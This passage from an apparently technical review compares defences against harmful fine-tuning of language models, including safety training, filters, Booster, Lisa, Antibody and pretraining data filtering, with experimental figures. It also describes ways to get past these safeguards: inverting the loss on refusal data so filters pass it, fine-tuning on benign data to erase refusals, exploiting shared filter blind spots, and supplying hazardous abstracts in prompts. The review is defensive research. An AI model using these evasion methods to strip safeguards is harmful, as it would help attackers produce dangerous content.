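On Alpaca, safety training alone lowered the rate from 55.33% by 23.00 points, and BEA alone lowered it by 29.33 points. If these gains added up exactly, using both would give 3.00%. The measured rate was 3.67%, so they very nearly did. On the same data, the effects of SafeInstr and safety training overlapped. Together they gave 21.7%, which is better than either alone but worse than the 18.5% expected if they acted independently.

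On List, BEA alone left 14.00% of answers unsafe, but adding safety training raised this to 53.67%. Hsiung and colleagues class List as a harmful task because of its effect on the model, although its questions are ordinary. They tried seven safety-training sets, and all of them left between 53.67% and 64.00% of answers unsafe when combined with BEA on List, so the result doesn't come from one bad safety-trained model. Either safety training interferes with BEA on this task, or the 14.00% is an outlier.

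A possible explanation is that a safety-trained model already refuses the harmful requests in BEA's examples, so its loss on them is low and training does little to teach it what the secret string means. The number of examples may matter too. BEA's examples made up 1% of the Alpaca data, or about 500, but 10% of List is only about ten. Hsiung and colleagues did not test either idea. The evidence that BEA and safety training interfere on Pure Bad is much weaker. The percentages suggest a test of 300 prompts, in which case the gap of 2.7 points is only eight answers.

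Hsiung and colleagues call the contribution of safety training "additive", but not in the sense of the sum rule. They ranked safety examples by how closely the model's internal representation of each one resembled its representation of the customer's data. In all 16 comparisons with SafeInstr or BEA in place, models trained on the least similar examples gave fewer unsafe answers than models trained on the most similar ones, so the choice of safety data still helped when the provider added a second defence.

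The gains would add up arithmetically only if the less similar data gave the same benefit with or without a second defence. With 5,000 safety examples and Alpaca as the customer's data, the benefit was 5.0 points with no second defence, 10.3 with SafeInstr and 9.0 with BEA. With 1,000 safety examples, it was 3.0, 3.7 and 2.3 points respectively.

### Two improvements to the same safety training

Choosing dissimilar safety data requires the provider to know the customer's task in advance. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, propose a selection method that doesn't. It gives every safety example a weight, and adjusts the weights $w$ to solve

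$$\min_{w}\ f\big(\theta^*(w)-\alpha\nabla h(\theta^*(w))\big)$$

where $\theta^*(w)$ is the model trained on the weighted examples, $h$ is the loss on harmful data, $\alpha$ is the size of one simulated harmful step, and $f$ is the loss on separate safety examples after that step. An example gets a high weight if training on it helps the model to keep refusing after the simulated attack. The provider then trains only on the highest-ranked examples.

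Since Pharmacist changes only the safety data, a provider can combine it with any hardening method. Liu and colleagues selected 5,000 of 11,604 safety examples from BeaverTails, hardened Llama-2-7B with them, and fine-tuned it on school mathematics with 10% harmful data. These are the percentages of unsafe answers:

| Safety training | All 11,604 examples | Random 5,000 | Pharmacist's 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
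| Ordinary | 62.5 | 65.1 | 61.3 |
| RepNoise | 67.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 |
| Booster | 61.4 | 65.1 | 63.4 |
| Vaccine | 52.0 | 57.3 | 53.8 |
| Targeted Vaccine | 54.6 | 52.4 | 51.3 |

Pharmacist beat random selection in every row, but by less than four points. From a baseline of random selection and ordinary safety training, the sum rule predicts 53.5% for Pharmacist with Vaccine and the independence rule predicts 54.0%. The measured 53.8% fits both, so the experiment can't distinguish between the rules, which give nearly the same prediction when gains are this small. Booster did not help with random data, and adding it to Pharmacist was slightly worse than using Pharmacist alone.

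Pharmacist's data selection has a clearer benefit for speed than for safety. It cut safety training time by more than half, from 9.96 hours to 4.30 with RepNoise, though the selection itself took a one-time 3.87 hours. Compared with using the full dataset, Pharmacist improved safety with ordinary training, RepNoise and Targeted Vaccine, but not with Booster or Vaccine.

These models were also unsafe to begin with. The model that had ordinary safety training on all 11,604 examples gave unsafe answers 57.5% of the time, even after fine-tuning on purely harmless data. With a different safety dataset, the rate was 2.3%, and training on the half that Pharmacist selected protected the model about as well as training on the whole dataset.

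Liu and colleagues also tried choosing the safety examples least similar to the customer's task, as Hsiung and colleagues had recommended. On BeaverTails, this left 78.2% of answers unsafe, far worse than random selection. The two results may differ because of the quality of the examples, since dissimilar examples help little if they are poor. Hsiung and colleagues had replaced all the BeaverTails answers with ones from Llama-2-7B-Chat, so almost any selection would contain good refusals.

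*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combines two hardening methods. Vaccine protects the model's internal representations and Booster makes harmful updates less effective, so they could plausibly complement each other. The hybrid computes the gradient on safety examples with Vaccine's shifts in place, then adds Booster's correction. Each update takes about four passes through the model instead of one.

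After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, the hybrid had the best score from OpenAI's moderation model, at 0.315 compared with 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine (lower is safer). But it refused only 20% of harmful requests, compared with 50% for Booster and 30% for Vaccine. Akram and colleagues suggest that Vaccine mainly makes the content of answers less harmful while Booster mainly preserves refusals. The evidence is very thin, as they acknowledge. The test had ten prompts, so the hybrid refused two, Booster five and Vaccine three, and a second run of the same hybrid refused four. There was also no undefended run, so $H_0$ is unknown and we can't work out what either rule predicts.

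### Hardening with a training-time defence

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a hardening method and a training-time defence designed to work together. The hardening method uses Booster's penalty, but adjusts the penalty's strength at every update so that the drop in harmful loss keeps shrinking.

During fine-tuning, Antibody weights each of the customer's examples by how much the model prefers its answer to a refusal:

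$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

In the first formula, $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives the customer's answer $y_i$ to the request $x_i$, and $y_r$ is a stock refusal. The second formula turns the scores in a batch into weights that add up to 1, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. If three harmless examples in a batch score 3, a harmful one scores −2 and $\tau=1$, each harmless example gets a weight of about 0.333 and the harmful one about 0.002. Unlike the Bayesian Data Scheduler, Antibody needs no safety examples during fine-tuning, because it relies on refusals the model has already learned.

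This reliance is a weakness because if a few harmful examples get through and weaken the model's refusals, later harmful examples will score higher and get more weight. Antibody's hardening stage therefore also trains the model to give a stock refusal after a simulated harmful step. Nguyen and colleagues added the three parts one at a time, using Llama-2-7B and 1,000 fine-tuning examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest school mathematics.

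| Method | Unsafe answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training and fine-tuning | 23.94% | 10.90% |
| With the Booster-like penalty | 13.02% | 16.00% |
| With weighting as well | 4.44% | 13.83% |
| With refusal after a simulated attack as well (Antibody) | 1.24% | 15.07% |

Every step helped, but the table has no run with weighting alone, so it can't show whether the gains add up. The effect of the last step depends heavily on the others. When Nguyen and colleagues added it to Booster without weighting, it reduced unsafe answers from 9.06% to 5.34% with 1,000 fine-tuning examples but increased them from 44.49% to 48.45% with 2,500.

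Their appendix has a better test of additivity. They hardened models with Booster and then fine-tuned them with Lisa, which alternates between the customer's data and safety examples. Combined with their other results, this lets us compare neither method, each alone, and both together, for three models and three tasks. Again, 20% of the data was harmful.

| Model and task | Neither | Booster | Lisa | Both | Sum rule | Independence rule |
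|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, film reviews | 36.3 | 14.3 | 22.9 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, news | 34.6 | 15.9 | 20.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 9.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 23.9 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 1.3 | below 0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B, film reviews | 33.9 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 2.2 | below 0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B, news | 31.0 | 3.5 | 15.3 | 1.9 | below 0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen-2-7B, mathematics | 14.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 1.0 | below 0 | 0.6 |
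| Gemma-2-9B, film reviews | 40.8 | 28.5 | 34.7 | 4.1 | 22.4 | 24.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, news | 39.9 | 19.2 | 33.3 | 2.9 | 12.6 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 32.1 | 22.1 | 13.0 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 9.0 |

This is the strongest evidence that hardening and a training-time defence can be worth combining. The combination beat each method alone in all nine tests and beat the sum rule in four, including every test on Gemma. On Qwen, Booster alone had already removed most of the harm, and the results were close to what would be expected if the two defences worked independently.

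Two defences can reduce harm by more than the sum of their separate effects if safety collapses only after fine-tuning has done a certain amount of damage, a pattern that *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* found on Dolly. Suppose a model stays safe up to 50 units of damage, then becomes steadily less safe until 40% of its answers are unsafe at 80 units, where the harm levels off. Undefended fine-tuning does 110 units of damage, and each of two defences prevents 30. Either defence alone leaves 80 units, so 40% of answers are still unsafe, but both together leave 50, so the model stays safe. Booster and Lisa could work this way, since Booster slows the damage and Lisa's safety phases keep undoing part of it.

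Combining the two methods reduces accuracy somewhat. On mathematics, the Llama model scored 12.23% with both methods and 16.27% with Booster alone, though ordinary fine-tuning gave only 10.90%. Averaged over the three tasks, Llama and Qwen gave slightly more unsafe answers with the combination than with Antibody, while Gemma gave fewer. Two older methods used one after the other therefore did nearly as well as Antibody, which was designed as a single system.

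The training settings were fairly gentle, with 1,000 examples and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Antibody kept its unsafe share below 10% even after 100 passes over the data, but the share rose significantly at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. A combination of defences may stay safe over a wider range of settings than each defence alone and still fail at some of them.

Vaccine and Lisa would be another natural pair, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* doesn't show whether their gains add up. It compares Lisa only with ordinary fine-tuning, and Lisa lowered the unsafe share by 5.5 to 12.5 percentage points on five models. Testing whether the gains add up would also require results for Vaccine alone and for both together, on the same models and data. Booster worked well with Lisa, but that doesn't show that Vaccine would, and Vaccine did no better on average than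 ordinary safety training in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

### Filtering with hardening or repair

If a filter removes nearly all the harmful data, other defences may have little left to do. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, tested this while developing Refusal-Teacher, which combines filtering with a training-time defence. They first train a separate "teacher" model to refuse harmful requests. From its internal states, they compute a refusal direction $R$, the average state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. The teacher then does two jobs:

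1. It filters the upload by dropping every example whose prompt has an internal state too similar to $R$.
2. It guides the customer's model through distillation, in which one model learns to match another's probabilities for each next word. The customer's model learns from the filtered data and, at the same time, matches the teacher's probabilities on a set of safety examples.

The customer's model starts as a base model with no safety training. Ham, Choi and colleagues argue that safety-trained weights are a poor starting point because safety training has already moved them away from the weights the customer's task needs. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B on school mathematics. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of unsafe answers at different harmful fractions.

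| Training | No harmful data | 10% | 50% | Accuracy at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training, then the customer's data | 2.2 | 16.2 | 71.3 | 39.9% |
| Safety training, then the customer's data with SafeInstr | 1.0 | 6.4 | 53.7 | 42.2% |
| Base model on the customer's data and 1,000 safety examples together | 0.9 | 2.0 | 15.7 | 47.9% |

They base their argument on the first and last rows, but this comparison is unfair because only the last includes safety examples during fine-tuning. SafeInstr in the middle row comes closer to isolating the effect of the starting weights, and the base model still did better. This result is also uncertain because the two runs may have used different numbers of safety examples.

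This is similar to the interference that Hsiung and colleagues found on List, where earlier safety training made both training-time defences less effective. They found the opposite on Alpaca and SAMSum, so starting from a base model is not always better. A base model would also be less attractive to a customer who wants a capable chat assistant, because it lacks the rest of the developer's instruction training as well as the safety training.

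The Refusal-Teacher paper is less convincing on why its method works. It argues that the customer's data and the safety data pull the weights in opposite directions, and that filtering and distillation reduce this conflict. But when the base model was trained on both kinds of data, more than 35% of the compared gradients conflicted, against under 5% with safety-trained weights, yet the base model ended up both safer and more accurate.

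Refusal-Teacher combines distillation and filtering, and its evaluation covers each part alone, both together and neither, with 10% harmful data. The share of unsafe answers was 2.0% with neither, 2.2% with distillation, 0.6% with filtering and 0.5% with both. There were 1,000 test answers, so the last two figures differ by a single answer. Accuracy, however, seemed to improve only when the two parts were combined. It fell from 47.9% to 46.2% with distillation alone and to 46.5% with filtering alone, but rose to 49.0% with both.

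Ham, Choi and colleagues also added a filter to each rival method, which tests filtering with hardening and filtering with repair. The filter was a version of Llama Guard that they had trained further. With 1,000 fine-tuning examples, filtering alone left fewer than 2% of answers unsafe at every harmful fraction up to 50%, so a second defence could hardly improve on it. The results for 2,500 examples, 10% of them harmful, leave a little more room:

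| Other defence | Unsafe answers without the filter | With the filter | Independence rule | Accuracy with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 4.4% | – | 44.4% |
| RepNoise (hardening) | 68.1% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 42.5% |
| Vaccine (hardening) | 40.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 33.3% |
| Booster (hardening) | 59.3% | 2.0% | 4.1% | 48.3% |
| Lisa (training-time) | 11.3% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 42.7% |
| Antidote (repair) | 37.1% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 48.4% |

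Without the filter, Booster prevented only about 6% of the harm, but with it, Booster more than halved the harm that remained after filtering. This fits its results in TamperBench, where it helped only when little of the data was harmful. A filter can reduce the harmful data to an amount that hardening can handle.

Combining filtering with repair also worked. Antidote reduced the filtered model's share of unsafe answers from 4.4% to 1.5%, a larger reduction than expected if the two defences acted independently, and accuracy was four points higher than with the filter alone. But all these gains are small in absolute terms. Together, the filter and Antidote reduced unsafe answers by 62 percentage points, and the filter accounts for about 59 of them.

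The results were very different when the harmless data consisted of general instructions from AlpacaEval. Adding the filter raised the unsafe share from 23.7% to 46.5% with no other defence, from 29.4% to 57.9% with Booster and from 8.7% to 24.0% with Antidote. By the definition above, the filter and Antidote interfered. But removing harmful examples should not make a model twice as harmful, and the task score of the model with no other defence also rose, from 32.7% to 67.9%, so some other difference between the runs may be responsible. The filtered models may have become better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

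### Why shared blind spots weaken a combination

The independence rule assumes that whatever gets past one defence is no harder than usual for the next. Suppose two defences miss a harmful example $x$ with probabilities $m_A(x)$ and $m_B(x)$. Averaged over all harmful examples, the share that both miss is

$$\mathbb{E}[m_A m_B] = \mathbb{E}[m_A]\,\mathbb{E}[m_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(m_A, m_B)$$

The covariance is positive when both defences tend to miss the same examples. Suppose 80% of the harmful examples in an upload are openly harmful and 20% are disguised. Each of two filters misses 5% of the open ones and all of the disguised ones, or 24% overall. If their mistakes were independent across all the harmful examples, the pair would miss $0.24^2 = 5.8\%$. If their mistakes are independent only on the open examples, the pair misses $0.8\times0.05^2 + 0.2 = 20.2\%$, so the second filter lowers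 the miss rate by only 3.8 percentage points. Adding more filters of the same kind could not bring the rate below 20%, because they would all miss the disguised examples.

Defences at different stages can miss the same attacks if they learn from the same harmful examples. In the Booster and Lisa experiments, the harmful data for the hardening, the attack and the test all came from BeaverTails, although Nguyen and colleagues removed examples that appeared in more than one of these sets. Ham, Choi and colleagues trained their version of Llama Guard partly on BeaverTails, which was also the source of their attack. Without that training, Llama Guard was much worse at recognising harmful BeaverTails prompts, with an F1 score of 64.1% (100% would mean that it caught every harmful prompt and flagged no harmless ones). If an attacker's examples are unfamiliar to both the filter and the hardened model,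 the combination could do far worse than these tests suggest.

Two defences can also depend on the same signal. Antibody's hardening and weighting both rely on the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The weighting still worked when Nguyen and colleagues used harmful examples from a different source, Qi and colleagues (2023), because the model still preferred refusals to the answers in those examples. The signal would be weaker for examples that no safe model would refuse.

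The lifecycle survey tests an attack of this kind by fine-tuning a model twice on the same ten harmless questions, about subjects like building a birdhouse, with different answers each time. This reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from 74% to 6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 100% to 22% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The data contains no harmful examples for a content filter to remove or for Antibody's weighting to suppress.

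A safety test of the finished model would reveal this damage, giving the provider a reason to repair it. Testing and repair therefore complement a content filter better than a second content filter would, because their mistakes depend less on how harmful the training data looks. However, both can miss a backdoor if the provider doesn't know the trigger.

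## Which defences remain when the user controls the data and the training?

Filters, safety tests and repairs can compensate for one another's errors only if the provider has access to both the training data and the finished model. That access depends on who controls the fine-tuning job.

### Four ways to divide control

Each of these arrangements gives the user more control than the one before:

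1. *The provider runs everything.* The insurer describes the task, and the provider's staff gather the examples, train the model and serve it.
2. *The user chooses the data and some settings.* The insurer uploads its letters and picks a model and a training method. The provider's own code does the training.
3. *The user writes the training loop on the provider's machines.* The insurer's program decides which examples to use, how to calculate the loss and when to update the weights. The provider's machines store the weights and do the arithmetic.
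4. *The user downloads the weights.* The insurer trains and runs the model on its own hardware.

The table shows which defences a provider can enforce, meaning the user can't simply leave them out. It includes pretraining data filtering, which removes dangerous text from the corpus before the model is first trained.

| Defence | Provider runs everything | User chooses data and settings | User writes the training loop | User downloads the weights |
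|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data filtering | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Training-time defence | Yes | Yes | Only simple limits, such as a cap on updates | No |
| Safety test of the finished model | Yes | Yes | Yes, before serving or exporting it | No |
| Repair | Yes | Yes | Only while the provider serves the model | No |
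| Screening prompts and answers | Yes | Yes | Only while the provider serves the model | No |

"Yes" in the first two rows means the protection is in the weights when the user starts training. It may not survive that training.

Data filtering is only partly enforceable in the third arrangement, where the user writes the loss function and can turn safe data into an attack. Ordinary training on a harmful request $x$ with a refusal $r$ minimises $-\log p(r\mid x)$, which makes the refusal more likely. If the user's code drops the minus sign, the same example makes the refusal less likely. Every answer in the data would be a refusal, so a filter that checks for harmful answers would pass all of them. Too many such updates would probably wreck the model, but a few mixed with ordinary training might be enough for the attack to work. A safety test of the finished model could still reveal the damage.

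### What fine-tuning services check in 2026

OpenAI's service follows the second arrangement. It screens uploaded training files and tests finished models in 13 categories. According to an error message quoted in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on the company's forum, the moderation system blocked a customer's training file because too many examples violated OpenAI's policies. The customer had already run the file through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very strict threshold, and it had flagged nothing. This is a single complaint, but it suggests that OpenAI screens files with more than the public model, which did poorly in the GradShield tests.

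Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes similar checks for OpenAI models on Azure, its cloud service. Before training, Microsoft checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if anything exceeds a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds. The page covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, so the checks on newer models may differ.

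Both companies reject the file or the model and leave the customer to fix the data and try again. Neither describes removing bad examples or repairing a damaged model. Both tell the customer which categories failed, and Microsoft doesn't charge for a failed job. That is fair to an honest customer, but it also gives an attacker free feedback on what to disguise next. However, the provider can see each attempt and can close the attacker's account.

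A provider in this position could run more thorough checks. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tests an auditing agent, a language model that examines the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning, then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score. More than 1,400 audits covered eight published attacks and five harmless fine-tuned models. The agent could detect harmful fine-tuning before deployment, whereas basic moderation of the data could not detect the attacks.

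However, OpenAI is leaving this market. Since July 2, 2026, it has accepted new fine-tuning jobs only from organisations that have used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. The shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Qi and colleagues attacked in 2023, was October 23, 2026.

Thinking Machines, a newer AI company, offers the third arrangement through a service called Tinker. Users bring their own data, loss functions and training loops. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it can still monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow it to monitor customers' data and activity but don't require it to. The terms make customers responsible for their datasets and don't promise that the company will screen data or test finished models, though it may do both.

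The terms also let customers download the weights of certain open models after fine-tuning them, which moves the job into the fourth arrangement. Any safety test would have to come before the download. The insurer probably couldn't use the service on these standard terms, because they prohibit uploading legally protected health and financial information.

### The argument that only hardening is left

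Hossain and colleagues use the difference between hosted and open-weight models to justify TamperBench's focus on hardening. They write that training-time defences and repair "presuppose centralized control over fine-tuning", which nobody has once the weights are public. Their argument has three premises:

1. Training-time defences and repair work only if someone applies them during or after fine-tuning.
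2. The developer of an open-weight model can't apply them to other people's copies, or make the users do it.
3. Hardening is already in the weights when a user downloads them.

Hardening is therefore the only one of these defences that is sure to be present in every copy of the model. The developer cannot filter the fine-tuning data, because they never see it.

The first premise is true almost by definition. The second is true of technical enforcement, though a developer can still set rules. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the company's downloadable models, forbids users to disable a model's safety measures in order to produce prohibited content. Such a rule may deter a business with a reputation to protect, but it does little to stop an anonymous user whose training the company can't see.

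The provider can also keep more control than the argument implies. In the third arrangement, the user decides the order of the updates, so the provider can't run a defence such as Lisa, which needs to alternate between the user's data and safety examples. But the provider can still test the resulting model and refuse to serve it.

#### Users who want a safe model

The argument leaves out users who are willing to apply the other defences themselves. The insurer does not want to run a model that helps with fraud. If it downloads an open-weight model, it can filter its letters, add refusals to the training data, test the result and repair any damage. It is then acting as its own provider, so the earlier experimental findings on those defences apply to it.

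Developers can make this easier. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), which accompanies the open-weight model Inkling, recommends that businesses run their own safety evaluations and add content filters, and it names Llama Guard as a compatible one. A developer could go further by publishing safety examples, a test set and the base weights that Safe LoRA needs. This would take little effort, since a repair can take as few as ten safety examples.

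This objection narrows the argument to careless or hostile users, who call for different levels of protection. A careless user trains once, with ordinary data and settings, and never tries to defeat the defence. Hardening could help with careless users even if it would fail against an attacker, although RepNoise did not help when the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca. Hostile users are common too. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

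#### Being available and being effective

The third premise shows only that hardening is present when training starts, not that it works. In TamperBench's main tests, every hardened model became highly harmful under at least one attack. If the other defences are unavailable and hardening fails, none of these kinds of defence will stop a determined attacker. The argument still supports doing research on hardening, which is all that Hossain and colleagues use it for, but it doesn't justify relying on hardening today.

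Casper and colleagues go further, arguing that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make the process sufficiently burdensome.

Thinking Machines likewise did not treat refusals as a durable safeguard when deciding whether to release Inkling. It fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, then tested their capabilities in fields including biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. These versions were no more capable than existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

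This reasoning depends on what other developers have already released. If every developer compares its model with the most dangerous one available, a single careless release lowers the standard for all of them. The test is also of little use for harms that require no special expertise, such as writing a convincing scam. It does suit dangerous technical knowledge, because it measures what the model could do once its refusals were gone.

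### Leaving the knowledge out

Hossain and colleagues mention an alternative to refusals that TamperBench doesn't focus on, which is to ensure the model lacks dangerous knowledge. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, an attacker who removes its refusals gains much less, because they still have to teach it the subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons but otherwise to be as capable as before. Their full filter has two stages:

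1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model had compiled the list from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus, and more than 90% of documents pass at this point.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and estimates how likely each is to contain the unwanted knowledge. Documents above a threshold are removed.

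The first stage takes little computation and reduces the text the classifier has to process to less than a tenth of the corpus. Running it took about 0.83% as much computation as training the language model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of general text, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. They left the data unfiltered for one model. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document that the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the general text and 9.36% of the later material. For the "weak filter" model, they used the classifier on the later material, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%. They repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same amount.

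O'Brien and colleagues tested for dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions that stand in for knowledge useful to a bioterrorist but are not dangerous themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never saw the options together, and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

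On this second version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than the best hardened models. They showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

#### How much fine-tuning the filtered models withstood

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. They fine-tuned them for two passes over the same kind of scientific text that the filter was built to remove, 305 million tokens in all. With 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each batch, this comes to

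$$\frac{305{,}000{,}000}{16\times 2{,}048}\approx 9{,}300$$

updates, close to the 10,000 they report. They ran the attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues put the improvement over hardening at more than a factor of ten.

The hardening methods in this comparison were circuit breaking, on its own and with an addition called latent adversarial training. Circuit breaking scrambles how a model processes harmful text. If $h_0(x)$ is the original model's internal state for a text $x$ and $h(x)$ is the new one, it minimises

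$$c_1\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_{\text{harm}}),\,h(x_{\text{harm}}))\big)+c_2\,\big\|h(x_{\text{safe}})-h_0(x_{\text{safe}})\big\|$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the balance between the two parts. The first part is zero once the new state for a harmful text has nothing in common with the old direction. The second keeps the states for harmless text where they were. Latent adversarial training adds disturbances to the internal states that are meant to bring the harmful behaviour back, and trains the model to resist them, much as Vaccine does for refusals.

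Even harmless fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking. After training on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, the models with circuit breaking regained their knowledge of the hazardous topics, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Evidently, the filtered models had little of this knowledge to recover, while circuit breaking had only hidden it, as TAR and RepNoise did in the durability tests by Qi and colleagues.

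Ten thousand updates isn't much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, or about $140 at an assumed $4 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to get than the computing time, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That figure is only a rough guide to an attacker's costs, because it also covers the test questions, and some of the attack text came from published biology papers. An attacker who knows which papers to look for might spend far less.

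The models were also fairly weak. Training stopped once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, only slightly more than it would have scored by always choosing the longest answer. A much stronger model might learn the missing subject from fewer examples, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether such models would need more extensive filtering.

### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

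A model doesn't need to have learned a fact if the user can put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, because it interferes with how the model processes text on the subject, wherever the text comes from. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore cover different attacks:

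| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 example questions with answers in the prompt | Some protection | More protection | Most protection |
| Artificial changes to the model's internal state | Good when the options are hidden, weak on multiple choice | Better on multiple choice | Better than filtering alone |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Strong protection | Weak protection | About the same as filtering, perhaps slightly better |
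| Abstract containing the answer in the prompt | No protection | Protection | Protection |
| Fine-tuning, then an abstract in the prompt | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Each method here mainly covers attacks that the other misses, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that Booster and Lisa together reduced the harm from a single attack. The last row shows the limit of the combination, where fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking and the abstract then supplies what filtering left out.

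For an open-weight model, that attack is easy to carry out if the attacker has the right papers. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the information with a search tool gets little extra help from a model that repeats it. This argument is persuasive for a single fact, but less so for a capable model that could combine many papers into a plan and correct the user's mistakes. Multiple-choice questions don't test those abilities.

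With a hosted model, the same weakness can be useful. A provider could keep the hazardous material in a separate database and give access only to vetted researchers, while everyone else uses a model without that knowledge.

The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then mixed the results into the later stage of training. This was no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the models still learned enough about the subject from the false documents to guess well.

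### Missing knowledge and lost refusals

Pretraining filtering withstood many more updates than Booster or TAR, but the methods have different aims, so this doesn't justify ranking it above them. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no instruction training, so they had no refusals to lose, and the experiment measured only their knowledge.

To be useful to someone planning harm, a model has to comply and also give a good answer. If it complies with a share $c$ of requests and a share $k$ of its answers are good enough to use, then it gives usable help on a share

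$$u=c\times k$$

of them. Refusal training lowers $c$, and pretraining filtering lowers $k$. Suppose one model has refusal training but unfiltered knowledge, and another has filtered knowledge but no refusal training. An attacker fine-tunes both on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, none of them about biology. With invented figures, the share of usable answers might change like this:

| Model and request | Before the attack | After the attack |
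|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, hazardous biology | 5% × 80% = 4% | 100% × 80% = 80% |
| Filtered knowledge, hazardous biology | 100% × 10% = 10% | 100% × 10% = 10% |
| Refusal training, scam email | 5% × 100% = 5% | 100% × 100% = 100% |
| Filtered knowledge, scam email | 100% × 100% = 100% | 100% × 100% = 100% |

The filtered model is much safer on biology after the attack but no safer on scams at any point. No filter could make it safer on scams (the last row) without removing most of what the model knows about writing email. The number of updates each defence withstands isn't comparable, because a few examples of compliance are enough to remove refusals, whereas teaching biology takes text that contains the biology. Filtering can be fairly compared with circuit breaking, though, because O'Brien and colleagues tested both on the same knowledge.

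Experiments on toxic text support the distinction. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered data. Other researchers had suggested that a model must understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to propensities, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, which a model can show without precise knowledge. Facts about virology, however, come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove them. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, and it fits the results so far.

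Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their review about where filtering works. It seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for toxicity, refusals or narrower scientific topics. They leave open whether it can separate closely connected skills, such as attacking and defending computer systems. They also cite a study by Wallace and colleagues that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, so the details of the filter may matter a great deal. The review and *Deep Ignorance* share two lead authors, Casper and O'Brien, so the review's favourable view of filtering is not independent support.

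### Can pretraining do more than filter?

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trains a model on a filtered corpus and interrupts the training with gradient ascent updates that make the unwanted text harder for the model to predict. RepNoise uses a similar term in safety training, whereas *DETER* suppresses the text while the model is still forming its knowledge.

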